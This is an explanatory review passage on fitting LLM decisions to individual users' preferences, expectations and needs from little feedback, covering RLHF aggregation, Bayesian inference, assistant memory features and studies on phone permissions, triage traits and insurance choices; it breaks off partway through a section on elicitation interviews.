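# Aligning LLM decisions with a person's expectations, preferences and needs using little feedback

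## What does it mean for an LLM's decisions to fit one person?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. People increasingly use LLMs for decision support, in which a model recommends or chooses an option for a person, such as a flight, a film or a way to divide savings. Many of these decisions have no answer that is right for everybody. Fitting a model to an individual, which researchers call personalised alignment, therefore depends partly on learning about that person. This is usually difficult because the person has told the model almost nothing.

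Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use lists of flights to study how well an LLM's decisions fit one person. One list offers a $100 flight that takes 10 hours 15 minutes with two stops, a $370 flight that takes 7 hours 13 minutes with one stop, and a $750 nonstop flight that takes 4 hours 24 minutes. The $100 flight would suit a student with little money and a free weekend, while the nonstop flight would suit a job applicant who has an interview that afternoon and an employer paying for the ticket. The list alone therefore doesn't determine which flight to recommend. According to van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, LLMs without specific training often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. An LLM that assumed this would recommend the $100 flight to both people,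 which would suit the student only by chance and might make the applicant miss the interview and lose the job.

### Preferences, expectations and needs

A model can learn about a person's preferences from what they say they want (stated preferences) or from what their choices suggest they want (revealed preferences). *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and gets an itinerary with an extremely long layover. The traveller wanted to avoid such a layover but never wrote that down.

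Ellis and Huang also measured how well people's past choices and written instructions predict their later decisions. In their experiment, 267 people made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent, and then made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices from the old ones and 71% from the written instructions, and it needed only two old choices to match the accuracy it got from the instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, they worked about as well as the choices did, so written instructions can convey preferences, but people seem to have difficulty putting their own into words. The three-point gap is small, though, and lotteries with listed odds are more clearly defined than most decisions people ask an assistant to make.

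*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that behaviour is reliable evidence only about choices that people face in real life. The job applicant may have booked only cheap flights for years because nobody else was paying, so those bookings may not show which flight they would prefer now that someone else is.

A person's expectation is their prediction of what the model will do in a given case. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives a formal account of how expectations fail. A user has certain outcomes in mind and gives an instruction that would produce them if the agent worked the way the user believes it does. In the paper's simplest example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe state. A supervisor who wants the safe state but confuses the two switches will approve only of objectives that send the agent to the unsafe state.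 The agent has to work out which outcome the supervisor expected, because learning the supervisor's objective more precisely would not help. The long layover may be a case of this, since someone who believes that booking agents screen out terrible itineraries has no reason to mention them.

People also use their expectations to decide where to use a model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people guess where a model will succeed after seeing it get something right or wrong. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people misjudged where those models were reliable. People also hold a model and its user to different standards. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large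 language models*, asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to judge ways of splitting £10 with a stranger. They judged offers less appropriate when an LLM made them on someone's behalf than when the person did, although the most common response did not change. These are judgements about what a model ought to do rather than predictions of what it will do, but they suggest that a perfect copy of the user's behaviour could still seem wrong to people.

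A need is whatever serves the person's interests, whether or not they ask for it. Suppose the student has an exam the next morning and the $100 flight lands at 4 a.m. Booking it would honour the stated preference and match what the student expected the model to do, but would still leave the student worse off. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes a related category of "deep preferences", the ones that would best satisfy a user's deep values and commitments. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, distinguishes a user's immediate desires, their final goals, "background desiderata" that they would not think to mention, their right to decide matters within their own life, and their long-term wellbeing. The traveller's dislike of long layovers is a background desideratum,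 while the student's sleep falls under wellbeing.

### Training on everyone's comparisons at once

Developers usually fit a model to people in general before any particular user arrives. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators, who are often hired for the work, see a request with two possible answers and pick the better one. Developers pool these comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which scores how good an answer is, and then adjust the LLM so that its answers score higher. The reward model normally rests on the Bradley-Terry formula:

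P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible.

The formula has no term for the person judging. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes annotators interchangeable and treats their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. If 60 of 100 annotators firmly prefer the $100 flight to the nonstop one and 40 firmly prefer the reverse, the best-fitting scores put the $100 flight 0.41 points ahead for everyone. The scores would be the same if all 100 people wavered between the two, each choosing the $100 flight 60% of the time.

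Halpern and colleagues review a theorem about how Bradley-Terry training averages people's preferences when there are more than two options. Given unlimited data and a score for each answer that can vary independently, the training ranks answers by their Borda score, an old voting measure. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) states the result for "hidden context", meaning anything that affects annotators' judgements but is not given to the reward model, such as who the annotators are.

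Suppose 55 of 100 annotators rank the flights in the list from cheapest to most expensive, and the other 45 rank the one-stop flight first, the nonstop second and the $100 flight last. Against the other two flights, the one-stop flight wins 72.5% of comparisons on average and the $100 flight wins 55%. The shared reward therefore favours the one-stop flight, which is most people's second choice. Many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label. Under that rule, the $100 flight wins because it beats each of the others 55 to 45, and 45 people get the flight they like least. Both rules are defensible ways to pick one flight for a hundred people, but neither is needed when each person can have their own flight.

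Collecting more data of the same kind does not reveal what individuals prefer. Halpern and colleagues note that if each annotator gives only one comparison, an indifferent population looks exactly like one split evenly between two strongly opposed camps. Under mild assumptions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to tell such populations apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that identifying the different types of annotator requires rankings of three or more answers. In both cases, the system needs several linked judgements from the same person. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that RLHF also treats a deep moral commitment the same as a surface-level preference.

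Halpern and colleagues grant that pooling has worked well on tasks where annotators largely agree. For example, everyone wants a correct arrival time. The problem is confined to decisions where people differ, and there it shows up in models' behaviour. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose between two Facebook pages that a real user followed. Across 1,000 users, a generic agent leaned toward the more popular page, and an agent with a profile of the user leaned the same way less than half as strongly. Matz and colleagues attribute this preference for popular pages to LLMs favouring statistically frequent options, so RLHF may not be the only cause.

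### The problem in symbols

Fitting an LLM's decisions to one person requires only a small change to the formal objective. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes the reward as r(x, y, u), where x is the request, y the answer and u the user, and defines a separate best policy for each u. The hard part is learning what each user prefers.

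Here θ stands for the user's preferences, a for an action the system could take, and U(θ, a) for how good that action is for a user with those preferences. The system never observes θ. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), which introduced the flight task, θ is a list of weights on flight features such as carrier and price. Qiu and colleagues use departure time, duration, number of stops and price as the features. Their users are simulated by programs that answer in place of real people. Each simulated user has a strong or weak preference for high or low values of each feature, or no preference. That gives 624 possible users, which is every combination but one, presumably the one with no preferences.

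The system can have a belief, which is a probability for each θ the user might have. When feedback arrives, the system updates this belief with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each θ by the chance that a user with that θ would have given that feedback, then rescales the results to add up to one. It then takes the action with the highest average utility under the new belief.

Suppose the $100, one-stop and nonstop flights are worth 10, 6 and 0 to a thrifty user and 0, 6 and 10 to a hurried one. If the system assigns both types equal probability, the average values are 5, 6 and 5, so the best recommendation is the compromise, the one-stop flight. If the system then observes that the user once took a slow, cheap train, as four in five thrifty users and one in five hurried users would, the probability that the user is thrifty rises to 80%. The averages become 8, 6 and 2, so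 this one observation makes the $100 flight the best recommendation.

An assistant can rarely learn that much from one observation. Qiu and colleagues built a program that follows Bayes' rule exactly, as an upper limit on what any assistant could achieve in their task. It picked the user's preferred flight out of three 58% of the time after one observed choice and 81% after five, even though it was given the set of possible preferences in advance.

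Feedback improves decisions, then, but the user has to supply it. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, put both sides into one quantity for the system to minimise, on average over users:

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

The letter s stands for everything the user has told the system, and C(s) for the time and mental effort this took, measured for instance by the number of words typed. The function f gives the user's own judgements, f̂(s) gives the model's judgements after it has seen s, and A is the distance between them. Li and colleagues call A "alignment", but it measures mismatch, so smaller is better. The weights α and β set how much mismatch and effort count relative to each other. Someone choosing an article to read may find even a few seconds of effort too much, while someone choosing a pension might gladly answer questions for an hour.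 In their experiments, Li and colleagues hold the user's time fixed and compare ways of questioning users only by the mismatch.

If A counts disagreements, this objective treats booking the wrong nonrefundable ticket as no worse than suggesting a dull article. Measuring lost utility instead, as U(θ, a*) − U(θ, a), where a* is the best action for that user, would give the worse mistake more weight. The objective also takes the user's own judgements as the target, so a system that minimised it perfectly would book the 4 a.m. arrival for any student who would have booked it unaided. The system therefore has to account for the user's needs in some other way.

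### What users can give, and what it costs them

Elicitation means finding out a person's preferences by asking them questions or showing them cases. A system can also learn from what the person does anyway. The main kinds of feedback require very different amounts of effort from the person.

| Feedback | Example | Cost to the user | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | "I hate long layovers" | Some writing, and the work of knowing one's own mind | General rules that cover many cases, minus whatever the user forgets or takes for granted |
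| Rating | Four stars for the one-stop flight | Seconds per item, but the user must keep the scale steady | How strongly the user likes something |
| Comparison | One-stop rather than nonstop | Reading two options | The direction of a trade-off, without its strength |
| Answer | Yes to "Would you pay $200 to save three hours?" | Little for yes-or-no questions, more for open ones | Whatever the question is about |
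| Choice | Booking the $100 flight | Nothing beyond the decision itself | Trade-offs with real stakes, among the options on offer |
| Edit | Moving a proposed departure to the evening | Checking the proposal and repairing it | Which part was wrong, and in which direction |
| Demonstration | Planning a whole trip while the system records it | The most time and thought | Many trade-offs at once, some of which the user could not put into words |

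Statements seem to give the most guidance for the least effort, since one sentence can govern hundreds of decisions, but they are easy to misread. Li and colleagues mention a user who says they enjoy tennis articles and who may want either news of the professional circuit or help with their own serve. Demonstrations take more effort. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the person must imagine a course of action and then produce it, whereas a comparison only requires a reaction.

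A system can combine all of these in one belief about θ. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats every piece of feedback as a choice among the things the person could have done. For example, a user who edits a draft has chosen that edit over all the others they might have made, including no edit, and the system works out which θ would make that choice likely.

When a person gives little feedback, demonstrations are probably more informative than comparisons, although comparisons can eventually establish more. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the full range of comparisons can narrow down the possible rewards further than demonstrations or corrections can. This is because a comparison can involve any two courses of action, while a demonstration only shows that one course of action is better than others with the same starting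 point. In the simulated grid worlds of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, however, demonstrations taught the system more at first, and comparisons became more informative later, for fine-tuning. Someone who gives three pieces of feedback may never reach that later stage, though the experiment did not account for the extra effort that demonstrations require.

### Why one person's feedback is scarce

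*Scaling Up AI Alignment* (Singh, 2026) reviews the main ways of fitting AI systems to human goals and finds that they all depend on human work. People have to write the rules that filter a model's output, devise the attacks that expose its faults, vet the documents it may rely on, and compare its answers. Comparisons became popular because people sometimes find them easier than direct evaluation, but Singh notes that they still take a lot of concerted effort.

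Feedback is scarcer when it must come from a single user. A developer who needs more comparisons can hire more annotators, but each user is only one person, and someone who flies four times a year makes only four flight choices a year. Xie and colleagues report that individuals often interact with a system too little for it to learn meaningfully from them, which is why many methods use data from people with similar tastes. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which concerns reward models for individuals, adds the problem of new users, from whom the system has collected no data.

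Users also have a reason to hold back feedback, because it takes effort now and improves decisions only later. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who must give up some immediate reward to signal what they really want. Only users who plan far enough ahead manage to steer the algorithm, and how far is enough depends on the type of user. The algorithm ends up steering the rest toward its own objective.

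Singh sees two ways to make limited human feedback go further. The first is to collect other kinds of feedback. These include demonstrations, instructions and remarks about good and bad behaviour, which people give more readily and without being asked, and rubrics, which are explicit lists of criteria that are hard to obtain but that a model can reuse. The second is to have a computational stand-in answer for the person. This can be an LLM playing a persona or a cognitive model of human decision-making, and some cognitive models need only a few data points to calibrate. Singh cautions that researchers still have to establish whether LLM stand-ins reproduce human preferences and decisions.

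## How far does a short written statement or profile get the model?

A model can use a written statement of what a person wants without retraining, so its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same for every user. An LLM produces its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. Suppose the job applicant's assistant receives the list of three flights along with the line "I can't be late, and my employer is paying." In the model's training text, people who write such things tend to take the quick option, so the line raises the probability of a reply that names the nonstop flight.

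In the notation r(x, y, u), the statement stands in for the user u. Training a separate model for u would require plenty of data from u, but a statement works without that data because the model already roughly associates what people write about themselves with what they choose. Where the statement leaves something out, the model uses its own defaults.

### What assistants store about their users

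By late 2026 the main assistants all let users store such statements. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* describes a text box that applies to every chat and holds 1,500 characters on the cheapest plans and 5,000 on the others. Claude has account-wide preferences and separate instructions for individual projects, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's Personalization Features*. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples that include an instruction, "Always give me vegetarian recipes", and a fact from which the model has to work out what to recommend, "Remember that I don't own a car".

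The assistants also compile a memory from earlier conversations. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, which it mostly added to when a user told it to remember something. OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming* explains that these notes went stale. Someone who had once asked for a dinner recommendation in Singapore could still get Singapore restaurants after flying home. Since April 2025 a background process has also gone through past chats and written up what seems relevant, and the June 2026 version revises these entries as time passes. Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can also use a user's files and connected apps such as Gmail (OpenAI, *Memory in ChatGPT*). Gemini can use past chats and connected Google apps if the user allows it (Google, *Personal Intelligence*).

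Claude saves its memory as separate topics during the conversation, and the user can read, edit or delete each one. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that memory is on by default for individual plans but leaves out sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics unless the user opts in. Claude never saves some facts, including immigration status and financial account numbers. These protections are sensible, but a traveller whose doctor has advised against long flights would have to opt in or mention the advice again at each booking.

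Users can have trouble telling which stored facts shaped a recommendation. ChatGPT shows a summary of what it has stored and sometimes lists sources under a reply, but OpenAI warns that the summary leaves things out and that the sources may not include every factor.

The model also has to apply a stored preference when it makes a decision. ChatGPT looks for personal context only when that seems likely to improve the reply. To test this step, OpenAI checks, for example, whether a user who once mentioned being vegetarian gets vegetarian dishes when they ask for meal ideas. In the company's results, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. The improved system still failed in more than a quarter of the test cases, and a model can also lose track of a preference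 during a long conversation.

Following a known rule is also easier than deciding a case that no rule covers. OpenAI illustrates the harder task with a request to plan a few free days in Singapore. ChatGPT suggested the usual sights when it had no memory of the traveller. With memory, it knew that the traveller photographs wildlife, needs strong air conditioning and likes quiet dinners, so it proposed a day at the wildlife parks and advised against the beach resort. The second plan looks better suited to the traveller, but OpenAI chose the example, so it isn't evidence of how often such inferences are right. Measuring that requires comparing the model's decisions with those of the people who wrote the statements.

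### A test with 307 people and their phones

*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain et al., 2025) made this comparison for smartphone permissions. An app asks to use the camera, microphone, location, contacts, calendar or photos, and the user allows or denies the request. These requests are so frequent that many people answer them carelessly, which makes them a natural task to delegate.

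The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Huawei, recruited smartphone users in the United Kingdom and the United States and kept 307 of them after quality checks. Each participant first wrote a privacy statement by answering four questions about how comfortable they were sharing personal information, how they traded privacy against convenience, which kinds of information they found sensitive, and what made them trust others. This took a median of 8.3 minutes. Participants then decided on 36 requests that named only the app and the permission, and on 16 that also described a situation. Excluding answers such as "not sure", they made 14,682 decisions on 111 different requests.

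The requests that came with a situation fell into three groups. Essential requests were needed for something the user was doing, such as WhatsApp asking for the camera when someone starts a video call. Sensitive requests had no good reason, such as Instagram asking for the camera after the user likes a post. The researchers expected people to allow essential requests and deny sensitive ones. They set no expected answer for discretionary requests, such as Duolingo offering three days of a paid subscription in return for access to the user's contacts.

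Six LLMs first decided without any privacy statement. Their decisions matched the majority of participants on 75% (DeepSeek-V3) to 86% (GPT-4.1) of requests, and all six allowed every essential request. Matching the majority is easier than matching individuals. If 60 of 100 people deny a request, a model that gives everyone the same answer can agree with at most 60 of them. More than 75% of participants made the same decision on only 4 of the 15 discretionary requests. GPT-4o agreed with each person's own decisions 66.5% of the time, and Mistral Medium 3 did so 67.4% of the time, but only 27% of the time for one participant.

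Groschupp and colleagues then added each person's statement to the prompt and ran GPT-4o and Mistral again on all 14,682 decisions.

| | GPT-4o, generic | GPT-4o with statement | Mistral, generic | Mistral with statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user's decisions | 66.5% | 70.4% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
| Model allowed, user denied | 16.4% | 10.4% | 10.1% | 6.4% |
| Model denied, user allowed | 17.2% | 19.2% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
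| Lowest agreement with one user | 38.5% | 22.0% | 26.9% | 17.1% |
| Highest agreement with one user | 89.8% | 100% | 91.5% | 100% |

Eight minutes of writing raised GPT-4o's agreement with users' decisions by about four percentage points, and Mistral's by less. Most of the change was towards caution, as the models granted fewer of the requests that users had refused and refused slightly more of those that users had granted.

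### Who gained and who lost

The average change was small, but results for individual users ranged from a gain of 55 percentage points to a loss of 33. Groschupp and colleagues read the statements of the ten users who gained most and the ten who lost most. Those who gained most tended to hold strong views and act on them. One wrote "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs" and then did roughly that. A short statement is enough for such a person, and the generic model works badly for them because they are far from the average.

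Some of the losers had written equally strong statements and then decided the other way. Suppose someone writes that they guard their data closely, then lets nearly every app see their photos. A model that follows the statement will get most of those decisions wrong, and a generic model given no information about the person will do better. The rest of the losers had written balanced statements and made mixed decisions. A statement such as "it depends on the app" is honest but doesn't help the model decide about a particular app. These patterns are only suggestive, because the researchers looked at just twenty people. The researchers also did not check systematically how often statements and behaviour conflict.

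Writing more helped only a little. The correlation between a statement's length and the model's agreement with its author was 0.18, so length accounts for about 3% of the variation between users. People who took the study more seriously may also have written longer statements. Half the participants gave their statement to a chatbot that could ask follow-up questions and half filled in a form, with no significant difference overall. It also made little difference whether the questions were about phones or about privacy in general.

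The generic model's defaults also seem to have carried over into its personalised decisions, though the researchers did not analyse this systematically. For each of 31 requests without a described situation, more than two thirds of participants chose to deny. Generic GPT-4o denied 28 of these and allowed three. With statements in the prompt, it denied the 28 in 91% of cases but the other three in only 35%.

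Adding up to eight of a person's past decisions to GPT-4o's prompt, along with the statement, did not solve this. Agreement fell by about one point and the model became more restrictive. Past choices were more useful in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, perhaps because lotteries are much alike, whereas a decision about Uber's access to the microphone may be little help in predicting one about Facebook's access to photos.

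GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 are old by late-2026 standards. Newer models may get more out of the same statements, but no model can do much about a statement that misdescribes its author. People are also not fully consistent. In the study, participants allowed only 77% of the permissions they reported having granted to the same apps on their own phones.

### When the user changes their mind

Agreement with a person's first decision is a poor target if that decision was careless. Groschupp and colleagues therefore showed participants some of GPT-4o's decisions, with its explanations, and asked whether they agreed. In 611 of these cases, the user had originally allowed what the model denied, or the reverse. On review, users preferred the model's choice in 49% of these cases, kept their own in 42% and were unsure in the rest.

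Users accepted the model's choice 60% of the time when it denied a request they had allowed, but only 27% of the time when it allowed a request they had denied. Those who switched to the model's choice most often cited its points about the app, which suggests that they had missed something the first time. Those who kept their own choice most often complained that the model had ignored their personal preferences.

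Participants gave these answers after reading an argument for the model's side and none for their own. As the researchers acknowledge, the reviews can't distinguish correct explanations from merely persuasive ones. This affects their main estimate, that the model's decisions were correct 79% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of request. For requests without a described situation, GPT-4o agreed with users in 71% of cases. Reviewers preferred the model's choice in 107 of the 195 disagreements they reviewed, or 55%. Counting 55% of all disagreements as successes raises the estimated share of correct decisions to 87%. This calculation treats every change of mind as the correction of an error, and it extrapolates from 195 reviews to about 3,000 disagreements.

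The sensitive requests show more clearly why a model shouldn't copy users exactly. Participants granted 45% of these requests, although the researchers had chosen them because they had no good justification. GPT-4o with a privacy statement gave the expected answer, which was to refuse, 87% of the time. Its low agreement with users on these requests (55%) therefore came mostly from users granting access that the model refused. A model that copied users perfectly would have given apps much more access than GPT-4o did.

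Even imperfect copying made some errors more common. When Mistral received the statements, the share of sensitive requests that it allowed but the user denied doubled from 4.4% to 8.8%. Groschupp and colleagues warn that a model following a very permissive statement may grant access that a generic model would refuse and that is wrong by the researchers' standard. That standard is debatable because all the apps were well known, and a person who trusts Spotify with their location has not necessarily made a mistake. But the people who wrote permissive statements were describing a general attitude, and few of them were probably thinking of Instagram's odd request for the camera.

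One remedy is to act on a statement only when the model is confident. GPT-4o's confidence, measured by the probability of the token that gives its decision, was a usable signal. If the system grants access only at 100% confidence, refuses at 50% or more, and passes everything else to the user, it handles 64% of the requests and never grants one that the user had denied. In 30% of the decisions it makes, however, it refuses a request the user would have allowed. The remedy also depends on the model, because GPT-4.1's confidence was almost always high and had no significant relationship to how much people agreed with each other.

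### Describing a person by traits

An attribute profile replaces the free-form statement with a short list of scores for traits that shape a person's decisions. A profile is less prone to contradictions than a paragraph, and a developer can test whether a model follows it by changing one score at a time.

Much of this work concerns medical triage, in which medics with limited time and supplies decide whom to treat first. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test with 62 triage scenarios and six traits. The traits are protocol focus (sticking to the rules even when an exception would do good), moral desert (favouring patients who behaved well), fairness, risk aversion, utilitarianism (saving the most people) and continuing care (preferring to stay with the current patient). Each scenario offers choices that express a high or low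 level of a trait, and the model must pick the one that matches the target level.

In one scenario, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief is more badly injured. A model with no profile treats the thief first. To make it act like someone high in moral desert, the researchers add a paragraph to the prompt that defines the trait and tells the model to favour, for example, patients who were hurt while helping others. In a matching paragraph for the low end, they tell it to decide by medical urgency or other factors unrelated to conduct.

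A single paragraph may not overcome the model's default, so Hu and colleagues added a voting step. They ran the model five times with the paragraph for the target level of a trait and five times with the paragraph for the opposite level, then subtracted the second set of votes from the first to cancel the model's default and leave the effect of the trait. Suppose the target is "high", and the "high" paragraph produces three votes for treating the thief first and two for the other patient, while the "low" paragraph produces five for the thief. A simple majority of the "high" votes would choose the thief, but after subtraction the thief has −2 and the other patient has +2, so the system treats the other patient first.

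With Llama 2 13B, the best of the four models, accuracy for low targets rose from 51% without a profile to 76% with the paragraph and 86% with voting. Falcon 7B barely improved, and it got worse for high targets. Both models are long out of date, but the method is still in use. It also makes the model write out its reasoning, which Hu and colleagues suggest could help users decide how far to trust it.

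*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) repeated the triage test with newer models, using the paragraphs without the voting. It also tried demographic labels on questions from American opinion polls. The prompt stated one fact, such as "you are a college graduate", and the model had to give the answer that best fitted that group. The figures are average accuracies.

| Model | Triage, no profile | Triage, with trait | Polls, no label | Polls, with label |
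|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 75.0% | 47.6% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 65.7% | 47.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 50.0% | 75.3% | 52.4% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.6% | 74.1% | 58.6% | 58.8% |

A model with no profile scores about 50% in triage because each scenario counts twice, once with a high target and once with a low one, and the model gives the same answer both times, so it is right once. Trait paragraphs raised accuracy to between 66% and 75%. Model size made little difference, as Mistral did as well as a Llama model ten times larger. Two versions of Kaleido, a model built to judge whether an action supports or opposes a given value, scored higher, at 81% and 83%. The scores for single traits are much less certain than the averages. Protocol focus, for instance, has only three scenarios, so one changed answer moves its score by 17 points.

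Demographic labels helped less, and they barely helped the largest model. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 54% to 63% on the answers of college graduates but fell from 70% to 56% on those of people earning $100,000 or more. Ravichandran and colleagues suggest that predicting people's answers may require combining several demographic facts. A trait also specifies which consideration should decide the case, whereas the model has to infer what people in an income bracket think. That inference may be little better than a stereotype, and it can be wrong about the person even when it is right about the group.

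The triage gain of about 25 points can't be compared directly with the four points from privacy statements, because the two tests measure different things. In the permission study, the right answer was whatever a particular person had decided, while in triage it was the one the trait implied. Hu and colleagues wrote the triage scenarios so that this answer would be obvious to a human reader. The result therefore shows that a model can usually act on a profile, but it doesn't show whether six scores describe any actual medic well enough to predict what they would do. Ravichandran and colleagues also set only one trait at a time, while in real decisions different traits often favor different choices.

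### Scoring the options and choosing the nearest

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) handles several traits at once with a method called few-shot comparative regression. The LLM scores every option on every trait, and a formula, not the LLM, then picks the option whose scores are nearest to the person's profile.

The LLM considers one trait at a time. Its prompt contains a definition of the trait, an explanation of the scale, all the options side by side and five similar cases that already have scores. It writes a short reason and then a score from 0 to 1 for each option. After it has done this for every trait, the system calculates the distance between each option's scores s and the target profile t. For two traits this is:

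d = √((s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)²)

Suppose the LLM scores two of the earlier flights on two traits, thrift and caution about arriving late. It gives the $100 flight with two stops 0.9 for thrift and 0.2 for caution, and the $750 nonstop flight 0.1 for thrift and 0.9 for caution. The student's profile is 0.8 for thrift and 0.5 for caution, and the job applicant's is 0.3 and 0.9.

| Option | Thrift | Caution | Distance from the student | Distance from the applicant |
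|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100, two stops | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| $750, nonstop | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.20 |

The student gets the $100 flight and the applicant gets the nonstop one. The LLM scored each flight once, and the system can reuse those scores for any number of other travellers. A user who disagrees with the result can also see whether the flight's scores or their profile caused it.

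The formula itself assumes that every trait matters equally. A traveller at 0.6 on both traits is slightly nearer to the $100 flight (0.50 against 0.58), but if lateness matters three times as much to them as money, the nonstop flight becomes the nearer one. Adams and colleagues leave such weights to future work. The formula also treats the traveller's score as a target to match, so it penalizes flights that exceed it. If two flights are identical except for price and the target for thrift is 0.6, a flight that scores 0.7 beats a cheaper one that scores 0.9, even though anyone would prefer the cheaper flight. Distance makes more sense for traits where a person wants a moderate amount, such as how detailed an answer should be.

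Adams and colleagues tested the scoring method on two collections of chatbot replies with human labels. The Moral Integrity Corpus scores replies to moral questions on six values, such as care, loyalty and authority. HelpSteer2 rates pairs of replies on five qualities, including correctness and verbosity. On HelpSteer2, Llama 3.3 70B chose the reply nearest to the target 68% of the time with the scoring method and 57% of the time when the prompt only described the target profile. On the moral questions, the figures were 59% and 55%. A model a twentieth of the size also did better with scoring on both collections, but never reached 60%. These results are modest, since guessing gets about half the HelpSteer2 pairs right.

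The advantage of scoring grew with the number of traits. When the profile included all five HelpSteer2 qualities, describing it in the prompt worked no better than guessing. Scoring also worked better for people with unusual profiles. LLMs tend to choose replies that rate highly on every moral value and quality, and models given a description of the profile had trouble choosing other replies when the target was low. The scoring method was about equally accurate for high and low targets, because the LLM's own preference among the replies no longer determines which one is chosen.

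The five worked cases in each prompt help mainly by showing what a given score looks like. When a model following a described profile instead received examples of correct choices, its accuracy did not reliably improve. The worked cases come from annotators, so the user doesn't have to provide any, but a developer needs a few hundred of them for each kind of decision. The method is also slower and uses a longer prompt for every trait.

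### The trouble with moderate people

Health insurance is closer to the decisions most people face than triage is. A buyer who tolerates risk may accept a high deductible (the amount they pay before the insurance starts paying) for a low premium, while a cautious buyer pays a higher premium for a lower deductible. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu et al., 2025) compared an older kind of AI system with GPT-4 and GPT-5 on 1,000 such decisions, each with four options. The three buyers were invented, with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1.

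The older system learned from 5,000 solved cases. For a new decision, it looked up similar cases, estimated the risk tolerance that each option implied and picked the option whose implied risk tolerance was closest to the buyer's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 received a description of the buyer instead of solved cases. They used the voting step from Hu and colleagues, with the descriptions of the other two buyers supplying the negative votes.

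Overall accuracy was almost identical, at 89.2% for both the older system and GPT-4 and 89.5% for GPT-5. This is encouraging for a system with little data about its users, because a few lines of description worked about as well as 5,000 examples. But the LLMs were nearly perfect for the two extreme buyers, so their accuracy for the moderate buyer must have been only around 70%, which is lower than the older system's.

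Mainali and colleagues suspect that language is part of the problem. Someone who avoids all risk or welcomes it is easy to describe, but a description of someone in between tends to use words from both extremes. The older system takes the number 0.5 directly and could take 0.4 or 0.6 just as easily. The voting step may have made things worse. When the best plan for the moderate buyer is also best for one of the extreme buyers, the negative votes count against the right answer.

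The permission study fits this pattern, since people with extreme views gained most from their statements and some people with balanced views lost. Most people are presumably nearer the middle on most traits. The insurance experiment also gave the models each buyer's risk tolerance as a score, such as 0.5. With a real buyer, the system would first have to find out this score. The experiment's correct answers came from a neural network's estimate of the risk tolerance behind each plan.

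## Which questions tell the model most about a user?

An assistant can learn a new user's risk tolerance, or any other preference, by asking. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) assumes in its model of such conversations that each question burdens the user. An assistant should therefore choose the questions that reveal the most.

### Five-minute interviews

In 2023, Li and colleagues tested generative active task elicitation (GATE), a method in which an LLM interviews the user. They gave GPT-4 a short description of the task and the conversation so far, and told it to write the most informative next question. They tried three kinds of question: invented examples for the user to judge, such as an article on fusion cuisine, yes-or-no questions, and open-ended questions about things like the user's hobbies. After five minutes, the user judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict those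 judgements from the transcript.

The 388 participants each worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Instead of talking to GPT-4, some wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and some in the article group labelled existing articles. Each combination of method and subject had 19 to 31 people.

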